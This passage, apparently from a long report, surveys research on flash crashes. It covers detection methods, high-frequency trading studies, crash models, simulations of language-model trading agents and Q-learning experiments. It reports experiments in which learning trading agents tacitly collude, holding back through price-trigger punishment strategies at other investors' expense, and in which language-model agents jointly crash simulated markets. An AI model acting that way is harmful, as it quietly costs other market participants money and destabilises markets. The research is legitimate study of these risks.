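| Cryptocurrencies, 10 October 2025 | Not known | Probably not | Not known |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Citigroup, 2 May 2022 | Apparently yes, but a trader entered the wrong order | Not known, as trading was thin | Yes |

Most of the "not known" entries belong to the episodes that look most like joint harms, partly because a fault inside one firm leaves evidence there that a regulator can demand. If fifty firms' programs interact, each firm can show that its own program worked, and somebody has to combine all their records to see what happened. Even the staff who examined the Treasury market could not do that for every related market.

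### How researchers define a small flash crash

Large crashes are too rare for statistical analysis, so researchers have studied sudden moves in single shares, which often last seconds or minutes. Their results depend heavily on how they define such a move.

A widely used rule for identifying sudden price moves comes from Nanex, the market-data company that disputes part of the official account of the 2010 crash. The price must move in one direction by more than 0.8 per cent, in more than ten trades and less than 1.5 seconds. Brogaard and colleagues used another method in a 2018 study. It takes the price change in every ten-second interval and keeps the largest 0.1 per cent, which researchers call extreme price movements. Because that percentage is fixed, a US stock that trades for six and a half hours a day has an average of about 2.3 such events a day, whether the period is calm or volatile.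 The method is useful for studying who trades during the largest moves, but the total number of events does not measure how dangerous the market was.

Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, use a method that looks for a sustained trend. At every second, they compare the recent average rate of change in the price with its recent volatility:

T = √(h / K₂) × (μ / σ)

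Here μ is the average rate of change, with most weight on the last five minutes or so, and σ is the volatility, measured in the same way over about 25 minutes. The window for μ has length h, and K₂ is a constant that depends on the weights. If a price swings widely but ends up near where it started, σ is high and μ is close to zero, so T is small. A steady fall produces a large negative T, even if no single drop is large.

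In a normal market, T roughly follows the standard bell curve and would fall below −3.1 about once in a thousand draws. But Bellia and colleagues test each of the 28,800 seconds in an eight-hour period, so about 29 of them would pass that threshold by chance on an ordinary day. They therefore require a value below about −4.9.

One example shows how much the two methods differ. Shares in Technip, a French engineering company, fell by 2.35 per cent in about 15 minutes on 25 June 2013 and then partly recovered. The largest ten-second fall that day was only 0.25 per cent, and it came earlier, when the price was volatile but had no clear direction. The extreme-movement method would have picked out that earlier period and missed the crash.

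### Whether high-frequency traders start, feed or dampen them

Bellia and colleagues found 148 flash crashes in 2013 among 37 of the largest French shares. Prices fell by an average of 1.35 per cent over nine and a half minutes. The researchers had records of every order, with a label from the French regulator that separated specialist high-frequency firms, investment banks with high-frequency operations and everyone else.

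Banks in the high-frequency category, trading on their own account, did most of the selling that started the crashes. In the 121 crashes that hit shares separately, the banks' market-making programs bought on balance, though not enough to stop the fall. In the other 27, which happened on two days and hit 13 or 14 shares at once, these programs sold as well. Slower traders did most of the buying, largely through resting orders they had placed long before.

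The market makers had a good reason to behave like this. In the separate crashes, they lost about 2,800 euros on average, while Bellia and colleagues estimate that buying everything the sellers needed to sell would have earned them about 28 euros. In the simultaneous crashes, they avoided losses by selling. The exchange's payments to market makers seem to have been far too small to keep them in the market during a crash.

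These results appear to contradict Kirilenko and colleagues, who found that high-frequency traders did not detectably change their behaviour as the E-mini fell in 2010. Part of the difference is in how the studies defined high-frequency traders. The French regulator classified firms mainly by how quickly they cancelled orders, which put about 82 per cent of all trading in its two high-frequency groups. Kirilenko and colleagues included only firms that kept their positions small, which would exclude a bank that sold heavily on its own account all day, however fast its programs were. The French study therefore shows that fast sellers started most of the crashes, but not that these sellers were the small-position firms usually called high-frequency traders.

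According to Bellia and colleagues, a study of extreme price movements by Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency traders on average traded against a sudden move and so dampened it. But when several shares moved sharply together, they traded in the direction of the move. The two studies' findings thus differ for isolated moves but broadly match for the simultaneous ones that resemble the famous crashes.

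Economists at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) studied small flash crashes in the 350 largest UK shares between January 2014 and June 2015. On average, the moves were driven by hybrid firms, which mainly traded for clients but might use similar technology to high-frequency firms. Barnes reports in *FCA says HFT firms exacerbate and profit from flash crashes* that high-frequency firms also made the moves worse and profited from them.

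In July 2019, Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019), in *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, described high-frequency traders' behaviour during small crashes as "virtuous". Their December draft, which covered 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010, called it "ambiguous". Three of them later used a new way of detecting crashes in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events* (Desagre, Laly and Petitjean, 2025). They found no evidence that high-frequency traders trigger these events, but concluded that the traders make them worse by trading in the direction of the shock. The researchers also say that the choice of detection method is critical and urge regulators not to draw hasty conclusions.

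The best-supported finding across these studies is that fast traders often add to a sudden move once it is under way, particularly when many prices are moving. The evidence that they start such moves is weaker and comes mainly from one country in one year. Selling first also does not prove that a trader caused the harm, because a bank that sold first may have been reacting to real news. On 17 April 2013, one of the two days with simultaneous crashes in France, the government had announced new austerity measures that morning.

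### Thin order books and ultrafast events

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied Nanex's definition to 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 2021. Nearly half of the events were upward jumps. The events clustered just after the main session opened at 9:30 a.m. and just after it closed at 4 p.m., when order books are filling or emptying.

Henrichs and colleagues' data did not identify traders, so they looked for a cause in the prices and volumes. Jumps tended to be larger when less trading had come before them. The gap between buying and selling prices usually began to widen before the event started. They conclude that these events mostly happen because traders have cancelled resting orders and left gaps in the order book, like those that Farmer and colleagues found behind large price changes in London. An earlier study by the same group attributed 60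 per cent of the events in 2007 and 2008 to a "large" market order, but it defined "large" by how far the order moved the price, not by the number of shares.

If they are right, one order arriving at an almost empty book is enough to cause many small flash crashes, without a loop of programs reacting to each other's sales. They also say that interactions between high-frequency traders and others do not appear to be responsible, but that is hard to establish with data that do not show who traded or cancelled. If several programs cancel their bids in response to the same warning sign, they have emptied the book together, but in these data it would look the same as a book that was always thin.

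The 2025 study also found that some prices recovered almost completely after a single trade, but most were still near their extreme after the next 50 to 100 trades. In the French crashes, Bellia and colleagues found that prices had regained about a third of the fall in the simultaneous crashes and about a quarter in the rest, measured on average 27 minutes after the low. Many of the events in these studies would therefore not count as flash crashes under a definition that requires most of the fall to reverse. Some were probably quick adjustments to a new price, with a little overshooting.

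### What the famous cases leave out

People remember crashes that were large, happened in important markets and reversed, so a list of famous crashes cannot show how often the same conditions pass without one. Banks hedge options every night, and most thin markets at midnight stay calm. Judging how dangerous such hedging is would require data on the nights when the same amount of it did no harm, and official reports don't cover those nights.

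The availability of evidence is another source of bias. Kyle and Obizhaeva chose their five crashes because data on the amount of selling had become public. They left out others, including the Treasury episode of 2014 (which they misdate to 2016), because no such data existed. The sample is reasonable for testing a formula for the effect of large sales, but it would mislead anyone asking whether crashes need a large seller, because crashes chosen this way will nearly always have one. Official reports are biased the other way, toward interactions, because investigators who cannot find a culprit tend to list several contributing factors, whether or not those factors acted on one another.

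It is also unclear whether sudden crashes have become more common. BIS describes the sterling crash as part of a series affecting a broader range of fast electronic markets than before. But BIS lists examples rather than counting all such crashes, and it notes that prices also gapped in markets where people traded by voice. Regulators and researchers also have much more detailed records now, whereas a share's 2 per cent fall lasting a minute in 1985 might have gone unnoticed.

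The count by Henrichs and colleagues is the most direct evidence. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, when small investors were driving up the prices of shares that professional traders had bet against. American Airlines alone accounted for 444 events. Without that day, the 2021 total is 969, still 84 per cent more than in 2014.

The remaining rise may not mean that programs had become more dangerous. The two samples have only 81 shares in common. More events pass a fixed threshold of 0.8 per cent in a year when prices swing more widely, and a requirement of more than ten trades is easier to meet if traders split their orders into smaller pieces. Two years are also too few to show a trend, particularly when one includes a day like 28 January. A better test would apply one definition to the same shares every year and adjust the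 threshold for each year's volatility.

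## Models that produce a crash from ordinary trading rules

Real crashes happen alongside bad news, faulty software or unusually large orders, so researchers cannot tell from trading records alone whether ordinary trading rules are enough to cause one. In a model, researchers write every rule and can leave out the news and the faults, and some models produce a crash without them.

### Why too few buyers are waiting

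*Liquidity and Market Crashes* (Huang and Wang, 2008) models a market with two equal groups of traders who face opposite risks outside the market, so whatever one group wants to sell, the other wants to buy. If everybody were always present, they would trade with each other and the price would not move. But taking part in the market is costly, for instance because traders must gather information or raise capital, and only the market makers are always there.

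Suppose Anna and Ben hold 100 shares each. Both then learn that their outside income will depend on the share price, Anna's as if she owned 30 extra shares and Ben's as if he owned 30 fewer. If both still wanted the equivalent of 100 shares, Anna would sell 30 to Ben. But neither knows exactly how large the outside risk will be, and they may not be in the market later to adjust, so both want less risk, say the equivalent of 90 shares. Anna, at 130, wants to sell 40, while Ben, at 70, wants to buy only 20.

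In the simplest case of the model, the benefit of trading grows with the square of the distance from the position a person wants, so Anna's benefit is four times Ben's (40² is 1,600 and 20² is 400). If the cost of coming to market is between their two benefits, sellers like Anna trade and buyers like Ben stay away. The market makers then have to buy the shares, which they do only at a lower price.

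When the outside risks are small, hardly anyone comes to the market, and when the risks are very large, everyone does. The price does not move in either case. Sellers far outnumber buyers only when the risks are in between, so price drops are rare but large, and they happen without any news about the company.

In this version, Huang and Wang fix the number of market makers. In a companion paper, *Market Liquidity, Asset Prices and Welfare* (2008), they let people choose whether to pay in advance to be one. The market then generally has too little liquidity, because a market maker helps everyone who may need to trade later but does not collect the whole benefit. Making it cheaper to enter the market at the last moment can leave everyone worse off, since fewer people then pay in advance.

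Kirilenko and colleagues cite this theory to explain how a large sale can cause a crash without any change in what the assets are worth. The E-mini's intermediaries never held even a tenth of the 75,000 contracts in the sell program, which is consistent with the theory. The theory fits other features of flash crashes less well. Huang and Wang wanted to explain crashes that recover slowly, whereas the E-mini was back near its earlier level in under half an hour. Sudden moves in their model are also nearly all downward, but US Treasury prices shot up in October 2014, and nearly half of the ultrafast events that Henrichs and colleagues counted were upward jumps.

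### Risk rules that make everyone sell together

In Huang and Wang's model, sellers arrive together because they gain more from trading than buyers do. Traders can also sell together because they follow similar rules for limiting their losses. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) distinguishes endogenous risk, which comes from shocks that a system generates and amplifies itself, from exogenous risk, which comes from shocks outside the system.

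Their main comparison is with London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. A walker pushes slightly sideways with each step. The pushes of a thousand people walking at random would normally cancel out, and the engineers had apparently counted on that. But when a gust of wind moved the bridge, everyone shifted their balance at the same moment, which pushed the bridge further and made everyone shift again. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then sharply when ten more joined.

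Danielsson and Shin argue that the same thing can happen wherever people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. Their banking example is value at risk, an estimate of how much a bank could lose on a bad day. Suppose a bank will risk at most 10 million dollars a day, and its model puts a bad day's loss at 2 per cent of its holdings. The bank can then hold assets worth 500 million dollars. If prices start to swing twice as widely, the model's estimate rises to 4 per cent, and the bank has to sell half its assets. Ten such banks with similar models would sell 2.5 billion dollars of assets in total. Their sales would make prices swing more widely still, and the banks would have to sell more.

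After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UK authorities suspended for several weeks a test in which life insurers had to show that they could survive a further 25 per cent fall in the market, because keeping it would have pushed insurers to sell shares into a falling market. VoxEU's *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk* criticises the international bank rules known as Basel II for assuming that if each bank is safe, the whole system is. On this view, what one bank does to protect itself may weaken the others.

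The crash of 1987 is Danielsson and Shin's best example of the harm trading rules can do. They report that portfolio insurers' formulas called for about 12 billion dollars of sales in the days before Monday 19 October, but that the funds had sold only about 4 billion, leaving the rest to be sold after the market opened that day. The formulas assumed that a fund could always sell at close to the current price, which stopped being true when so many funds had to sell at once.

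Danielsson and Shin accept that there should be little feedback when traders hold varied positions or are small compared with the market. Their theory is therefore a fairly good description of the share-trading firms whose programs paused at similar price thresholds in the 2010 crash. It describes the E-mini less well, because high-frequency traders and market makers there normally reacted to a price change in opposite ways.

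### A volume rule that feeds on itself

A single program can also create a feedback loop by reacting to the effects of its own trades. The example below uses invented round numbers, except for the 9 per cent rule and the size of the order.

In a simple model, a program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. Trading unrelated to the program's sales comes to 20,000 contracts a minute. Each contract the program sells adds *m* contracts to that minute's volume, including the program's own sale. The value of *m* is 1 if the first buyer keeps the contract and 5 if the contract is resold four times.

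If the program sells S contracts in one minute, total volume is 20,000 + mS, and in the next minute it sells 9 per cent of that:

next minute's sales = 1,800 + 0.09m × S

When 0.09m is below 1, sales settle where both sides are equal, at 1,800 / (1 − 0.09m) contracts a minute. The last column assumes that the program starts by selling 1,800 contracts a minute and has 75,000 to sell.

| m | Steady rate (contracts a minute) | Time to sell 75,000 |
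|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,980 | about 38 minutes |
| 5 | about 3,270 | about 24 minutes |
| 10 | 18,000 | just over 10 minutes, before reaching the steady rate |
| 12 | none, as sales keep growing | under 8 minutes |

Once *m* exceeds about 11, 0.09*m* is above 1, so there is no steady rate and sales grow every minute. The two booksellers' prices grew in much the same way, because the product of their multipliers was above 1. Even below that threshold, going from 5 hands to 10 raises the steady rate more than fivefold.

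The owner can raise the threshold by choosing a lower percentage. At 5 per cent of volume, sales would run away only if *m* exceeded 20, and with *m* at 10 the program would sell 2,000 contracts a minute instead of 18,000.

The example leaves out the price. Faster selling does no damage if enough people want to keep the contracts. The example also holds *m* constant, although *m* would probably rise as intermediaries reached their inventory limits and passed contracts on more quickly. It ignores, too, that some of the extra trading might come several minutes later and that a falling price would change how much everyone else trades.

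The real figures for 6 May are not enough to determine *m*, because nobody can observe how much others would have traded without the sell program. The program averaged about 2,700 contracts a minute on the way down, which at 9 per cent implies a total volume of about 30,000 a minute. If others would have traded 20,000 a minute anyway, *m* was about 3.7. If they would have traded 27,300, *m* was 1 and the only loop was the program counting its own sales.

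### Simulations with fast and slow traders

To include prices, researchers build agent-based models, which are simulated markets where each trader is a small program with its own rule. *Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) simulates slow and fast traders who share an order book.

Each slow trader trades at a fixed interval. Some buy when the price is below the asset's underlying value, others follow the recent trend, and they switch between these strategies depending on which has been more profitable. A fast trader acts only when the last price change was bigger than its own threshold. It then chooses at random whether to buy or sell, bases its order size on the quantity waiting on the other side of the order book, and places the order near the best price. A fast trader's unfilled orders expire sooner than a slow trader's.

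Jacob Leal and colleagues counted a flash crash whenever the price fell at least 5 per cent and recovered within 30 minutes. Over 50 runs of 1,200 simulated minutes each, their model produced an average of 8.8 flash crashes per run with fast traders and none without them. No fast trader was programmed to cause a fall. A large price change brought many of them into the market at once, where they used up the waiting orders, and the price could crash when most of them happened to be selling. When fast traders' orders expired sooner, crashes were more frequent, but they were also shorter because fewer old sell orders remained to slow the recovery.

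Trading volume in the model also rises as the price crashes, as it did in 2010, although no rule in the model specifies this. But 1,200 minutes is only about three days of US share trading, so the simulated market has almost three flash crashes a day, unlike any large real market. For comparison, the simulation also removes the fast traders completely. This removes their speed, order sizes and short-lived orders all at once, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters most.

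Other researchers have tried to simulate the crash of 6 May. A 2012 model by Paddrik and colleagues has types of trader based on the groups that Kirilenko and colleagues found in the E-mini records. Its rules are deliberately simple, each trader deals in one asset, and one trader is a distressed seller. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) uses this model and links such sellers to the funds that control them, to examine how a crash in one asset could spread to others.

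The model's traders copy how people traded on the day of the crash. This makes the model more realistic but a weaker test, because a crash is then the expected result. A stricter test would copy behaviour from 3 to 5 May and then add the large sale.

A simulation can also start from a doubtful description of the event. Meng and Chen (2026) simulate the 2010 crash in an unreviewed preprint, *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, to illustrate the danger of many investors using similar AI systems. They attribute the crash to similar programs running similar strategies at the same time, but the account records show a more varied market, with many traders buying as the price fell.

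### Language-model traders in a simulated market

In September 2026, Wang and Saxena of Texas A&M University simulated a market that contains trading agents run by large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots (*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, unreviewed preprint). They first measured how three models trade: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They showed each model 108 market situations three times and asked for one order each time. Each situation included recent prices, the agent's holding of 300 shares, its profit or loss and, in half of the cases, a worrying headline about the company.

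All three models usually sold their whole holding when there was a headline. When only the price had changed, Luna never traded; DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its holding was already losing money; and Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 agents with these habits into a simulated market for one asset, which runs for an hour in one-second steps. The asset is always worth 100 dollars. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that, and sell at the same rate when it is above. One agent's sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to five times as much when the price has been volatile, which imitates the thinning of order books in 2010. Each agent decides every four minutes, at a different moment from the others,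 and if it sells, it sells everything in one order.

The simulation used three kinds of shock. The first was a false headline that reached nearly all the agents. The second was a program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. Value traders buy at that rate when the price is $2.50 too low, and the simulated price fell by about that much. The third was a program that sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, and its selling alone produced a crash the size of the one in 2010.

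The table gives the average deepest fall over 50 runs, in per cent, with no agents and with 400 agents using one model's habits.

| Shock | No agents | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Smaller sell program | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| 2010-sized sell program | 9.2 | 9.2 | 17.3 | 10.8 |

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5 per cent. After the headline, DeepSeek's agents caused a flash crash in 2 per cent of runs with 100 agents, 92 per cent with 200, and every run with 300 or more. Those 300 agents held 90,000 shares, fewer than the smaller sell program sold, but they did more damage than the program because they sold within one four-minute round of decisions. The smaller program never brought the market near a crash on its own, but it did in 94 per cent of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents. It took many more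 Gemini agents to have a similar effect.

The two crashes had different mechanisms. Luna's agents ignored prices, so the crash they caused after the headline involved no feedback loop. Hundreds of agents responded the same way to the same input, like the share-trading firms that stopped together in 2010. DeepSeek's agents did form a loop when the program was selling. The falling price put their holdings at a loss, so they sold, which lowered the price further for the agents that decided next. No single agent could have caused either crash, so both meet the definition of a joint harm.

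The loop is even clearer with stop-loss orders, an ordinary safety rule. Wang and Saxena set their agents' orders to sell at a 3 per cent loss. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the price then fell by more than half, because each wave of sales pushed other agents past their limits. When the 3 per cent limit instead stopped an agent from trading, without selling its shares, the 2010-sized crash was no deeper than it was with no agents.

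How much these results depend on the set-up varies:

- When each agent decided at its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in only 13 per cent of runs, though 600 did so in 97 per cent.
- When agents divided their sales into four orders, 200 of them never caused a crash after the headline, but 400 always did.
- When volatility did not thin the market, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the smaller program's fall only to 4.3 per cent, which is below the threshold for a flash crash.
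- When agents decided every minute instead of every four, they deepened the 2010-sized crash to 35.9 per cent, because they sold into the fall sooner.

The headline result has the strongest support. Wang and Saxena also asked Luna itself for each agent's decision as the simulated price moved, and 200 agents crashed the market in nine runs out of ten, in line with the habits they had measured. But this check provides little evidence about the loop, because Luna does not sell when prices fall. They measured the habits that drive the loop from nine answers for each market situation. When they resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller program into a crash ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

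The simulated market is also only about as deep as the market for a thinly traded share. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every headline run. That is about 1 per cent of the AI-run trading accounts that the US broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but they would all have to trade the same share on the same model's decisions. The simulated market is sturdier than a real one in another way, because its value traders keep buying however far the price falls, whereas many buyers left the market on 6 May.

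Language-model traders can also steady a market. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which an asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 dollars and later dropped to 90. The price followed the value more closely as language-model traders replaced random ones. These traders were given an estimate of the asset's value, while Wang and Saxena's were given only prices, their own position and perhaps a headline. Such an estimate gives a program a reason to buy when the price collapses.

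The benefit disappeared when every trader read the same misleading commentary, which claimed that the estimate was too high. The average pricing error then reached five to seven times its level with random traders alone. More traders did not help, because they were all wrong in the same direction. Ross and colleagues express this in a formula for the variance of the traders' average error:

variance = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

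N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of one trader's error, and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' errors. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. In a separate test with seven models, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010. With ten traders, the variance would be about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if their errors were independent.

More capable models also made more similar errors. But this finding comes from 21 pairs of only seven models, and each model appears in six pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide.

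### What a simulated crash can prove

A simulation can show that certain trading rules are enough to cause a crash, so a crash doesn't need bad news, a faulty program or somebody trying to cause it. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, calls flash crashes from interacting agents "mechanistically plausible", and simulations can't establish much more than that.

These models cannot show that their mechanism caused a particular crash, because very different rules produce similar price charts. Jacob Leal and colleagues get crashes only when fast traders are present, while Wang and Saxena get them from agents that decide once every four minutes. A chart of the E-mini on 6 May is not enough to tell which model is closer to the truth, and a researcher who knows what the chart should look like can adjust the rules until the model produces it.

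Models are easier to test on their other predictions, such as who holds the contracts at each stage, than on the crash itself. Kirilenko and colleagues tested a 2007 model by Weill this way. In the model, intermediaries wait until the price has dropped, buy while it recovers, and sell once it is back to its old level. But in the E-mini records, both groups of intermediaries were already net buyers as the price fell.

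## Experiments with agents that learn to trade and set prices

People wrote the rules that the programs followed in the 2010 crash and in the booksellers' spiral. A learning agent works out its own rule, so its owner may not know how it will behave, particularly among other agents that are also learning. Researchers study this by running several agents in a simulated market for thousands of rounds. A few of these experiments end in something like a crash. In most, the agents learn to compete less with each other, a less obvious harm that falls on everyone else.

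Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a method by which a program learns through trial and error which action pays best in each situation. The program keeps a table of what it expects each action to earn, and after every round it updates the entry for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest payoff

The learning rate α sets how much the latest result changes an estimate. If α is 0.1, a payoff of 0 lowers an estimate of 10 to 9. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It sometimes explores by choosing at random, but less often as training goes on.

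Other experiments use large language models, which read a description of the situation and reason about it in words. These models often don't learn from earlier rounds.

### A run on a sound fund

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a research bulletin for the European Central Bank by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), compared the two types of agent as investors in a mutual fund. The details are in their full working paper, *Ex Machina*.

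The simulated fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can choose whether to withdraw now or stay. Anyone who withdraws gets 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If W investors withdraw, each one who stays receives:

payout for staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ is the fund's condition, from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (excellent). If nobody withdraws, staying pays 2θ, which is more than the 1 from withdrawing when θ is above 0.5. If the other 29 all withdraw, staying pays only about 1.31θ, which is more than 1 when θ is above about 0.76. Between 0.5 and 0.76, the best choice is to do whatever the others do, so economic theory allows for either a run or no run. Above 0.76, staying is best whatever the others do.

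Anand and colleagues also ran a version with default risk, where θ is the probability that the fund pays anything. With θ at 0.8 and nobody withdrawing, an investor who stays gets 2 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The average payoff is still 1.6, so investors who care only about the average should behave as before.

The Q-learning investors trained for 500,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.1, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times. The language-model investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 with the same instructions, and the researchers ran them three times.

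| Version | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| No default risk | All withdraw when θ is below about 0.56, all stay above it | Split when θ is between 0.5 and 0.76, otherwise as theory predicts |
| Default risk | All withdraw until θ reaches about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default risk |
| Each investor sees θ with an error of up to 0.05, no default risk | More withdraw than theory predicts, but some stay | All follow the same cut-off rule |

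With default risk, the Q-learning investors withdrew from a fund in good condition. The following example uses the paper's settings to show how this can happen when θ is 0.8. Everyone is staying, and a program's estimates are 1.6 for staying and 1 for withdrawing.

1. The fund defaults and the payoff is 0. The estimate for staying drops by a tenth, to 1.44.
2. Good rounds usually follow, and the estimate recovers. But five defaults in a row lower it to 0.94. The chance of that in any given five rounds is about one in 3,000, so over a long training run it is likely to happen many times.
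3. Withdrawing now has the higher estimate, so the program withdraws and gets 1. It no longer sees what staying would have paid, and its low estimate doesn't change.
4. Only a random choice can correct the mistake. After 100,000 rounds the program still chooses at random 37 per cent of the time, but by the end of training it does so less than 1 per cent of the time.
5. Each withdrawal costs the investors who remain. Once 29 have left, staying pays the last one about 1.05 on average, and a single default can then lower that investor's estimate to 0.94.

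The programs learn from their own results and stop collecting evidence about an option as soon as it looks bad. This is known as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

Anand and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the payoff after a default from 0 to 0.75 and lowering the payoff in good rounds to keep the average the same. The range in which everyone withdrew shrank by about 20 points on the θ scale, and the programs no longer left a fund that was clearly worth staying in. With θ at 0.8, programs first settled on staying and then drifted back towards withdrawing. This drift took longer to appear at slower learning rates, and the slowest learners had not yet drifted back when the simulation ended. In another version, the fund could run out of money, so some of those who withdrew also got nothing.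 This made the run worse, and everyone withdrew until θ reached about 0.95.

The evidence for the mechanism is therefore good, but it is less clear that the harm comes from the interaction between investors. A program that was the only investor in a risky fund would also become too cautious after a run of defaults. When there are other investors, their withdrawals make the problem worse, as in the last step of the example. The paper's single-investor test has no default risk, so it does not show how much of the excess caution comes from the interaction.

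The result also depends on how the programs explore. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that if the programs kept exploring at a constant rate, good rounds would correct the estimates, but they consider constant exploration unrealistic because it costs money. That is true for a program learning with real savings. However, 500,000 rounds at one decision per trading day would take about 2,000 years, so any firm using this method would have to train its program in a simulator. Exploration there would risk no real money, and the outcome would depend mostly on how often the simulated fund failed.

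The language models had a different problem. Anand and colleagues used a second language model to sort the investors' written reasoning by what each one expected the others to do. With θ at 0.55, some copies expected the others to stay, so they stayed too. Copies withdrew if they expected a run, treated the others' choices as a coin toss, or looked only at the worst case. All the copies had the same instructions and the least random setting, so tiny numerical differences between runs must have sent their reasoning in different directions.

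Giving each copy its own slightly wrong reading of θ removed the disagreement. Every copy then reasoned that the others would withdraw if their reading was below some cut-off, and did the same. (The bulletin describes this as leading the models to take the same action. In the example in the working paper, 14 stayed and 16 withdrew, because their readings differed. They had the same rule but not the same action.)

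This part is based on one model and three runs. More of the copies stayed when the researchers removed all mention of funds and money. They suspect that training on human feedback has made the model cautious about money, but they did not test this.

### Trading agents that learn to hold back

The Q-learning investors in the fund hurt themselves, but Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that similar programs could also learn to make more money at other people's expense.

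The simulated market has several speculators who know what an asset is worth, noise traders who buy and sell at random, long-term investors who respond to the price but have no information, and a market maker who sets the price. Each speculator is a Q-learning program that remembers only the asset's value and price in the previous round. The programs cannot communicate.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, two speculators know that a share trading at 100 dollars is worth 110. Each 100 shares they buy raises the price by 1 dollar, and they pay the final price for every share.

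| What they do | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 250 each | $105.00 | $1,250 each |
| Both compete | 333 each | $106.67 | $1,111 each |
| One holds back and the other does not | 250 and 375 | $106.25 | $938 and $1,406 |

Both speculators make more if both hold back, but each can make even more by buying more while the other holds back. Rational traders who meet only once will therefore compete. Competition moves the price closer to the true value of 110, so holding back harms the market as well as the people who sell to the speculators at 105.

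In the experiments, the programs often learned not to compete fully. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank conference, compares their profits with what they would earn under full competition and as a perfect cartel. Profits were above the competitive level when there was little noise trading and when there was a lot, but not in between. Two different mechanisms explain this.

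When there was little noise and the long-term investors did not respond strongly to the price, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy. Each program traded cautiously as long as the price stayed in the expected range. If the price moved too far, which suggested that a trader had been more aggressive, they all traded aggressively for a while and their profits all fell. This threat discouraged each program from trading aggressively first. Dou and colleagues prove mathematically that fully rational speculators could maintain the same arrangement in these conditions.

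When there was a lot of noise, the speculators' programs could infer little from a price move about what the others had done, so the price-trigger strategy could not work. They still held back from trading aggressively, for much the same reason as the fund investors withdrew. Aggressive trading has more variable results, and after a few large losses a program stops trying it, so it never learns that the losses were bad luck. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price triggers. The mistake lost the programs money in the fund experiment, but it was profitable here because all of them made it.

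The two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the market and the programs' settings, which is good evidence that they are distinct. Less noise increased profits from price triggers but reduced those from the learning mistake. Programs that gave more weight to recent results made the learning mistake more often and profited more from it.

In either case, the market became less liquid and prices reflected the asset's value less well. Other traders got a slightly worse deal in every round, but no price collapsed and no single trade would look unusual to a regulator. A less liquid market might also fall further after a very large sale, but these experiments did not test that.

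Dou and colleagues describe the experiments as qualitative and a proof of concept. All the speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings, which they call instrumental to the result, though not necessary. They argue that firms would tend to end up with similarly basic algorithms anyway, because one firm's upgrade would prompt the others to upgrade and shrink everyone's profits. This argument is not very convincing, because it would also imply that firms never compete on technology, and trading firms have spent heavily on being faster than each other. As of July 2025, the paper had a request for revisions from the *American Economic Review* and had not yet completed peer review.

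Goldstein thinks there is little need to worry about whether the results carry over to real markets, since being in a laboratory does not change how an algorithm behaves. Even if so, real markets have many more kinds of trader, and their conditions change too quickly for an algorithm to learn as thoroughly.

Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*. He argues that colluding requires a secret agreement and that, according to the Wharton paper itself, there was no agreement, communication or intent. This seems right for the learning mistake, since no program is deterring another. The price triggers are closer to what a cartel does, because each program's restraint depends on the expected punishment. But the objection is mostly about law and blame, and the choice of word doesn't change how much investors lose by trading with the programs.

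### Planning agents and trend-followers

The programs in those experiments only reacted to past results. In a follow-up, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave them a planning module, which lets a program anticipate how the market will develop and choose a series of trades accordingly. Knowledge at Wharton presented this work to a wider audience in October 2026 in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*. The researchers also added trend-followers, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

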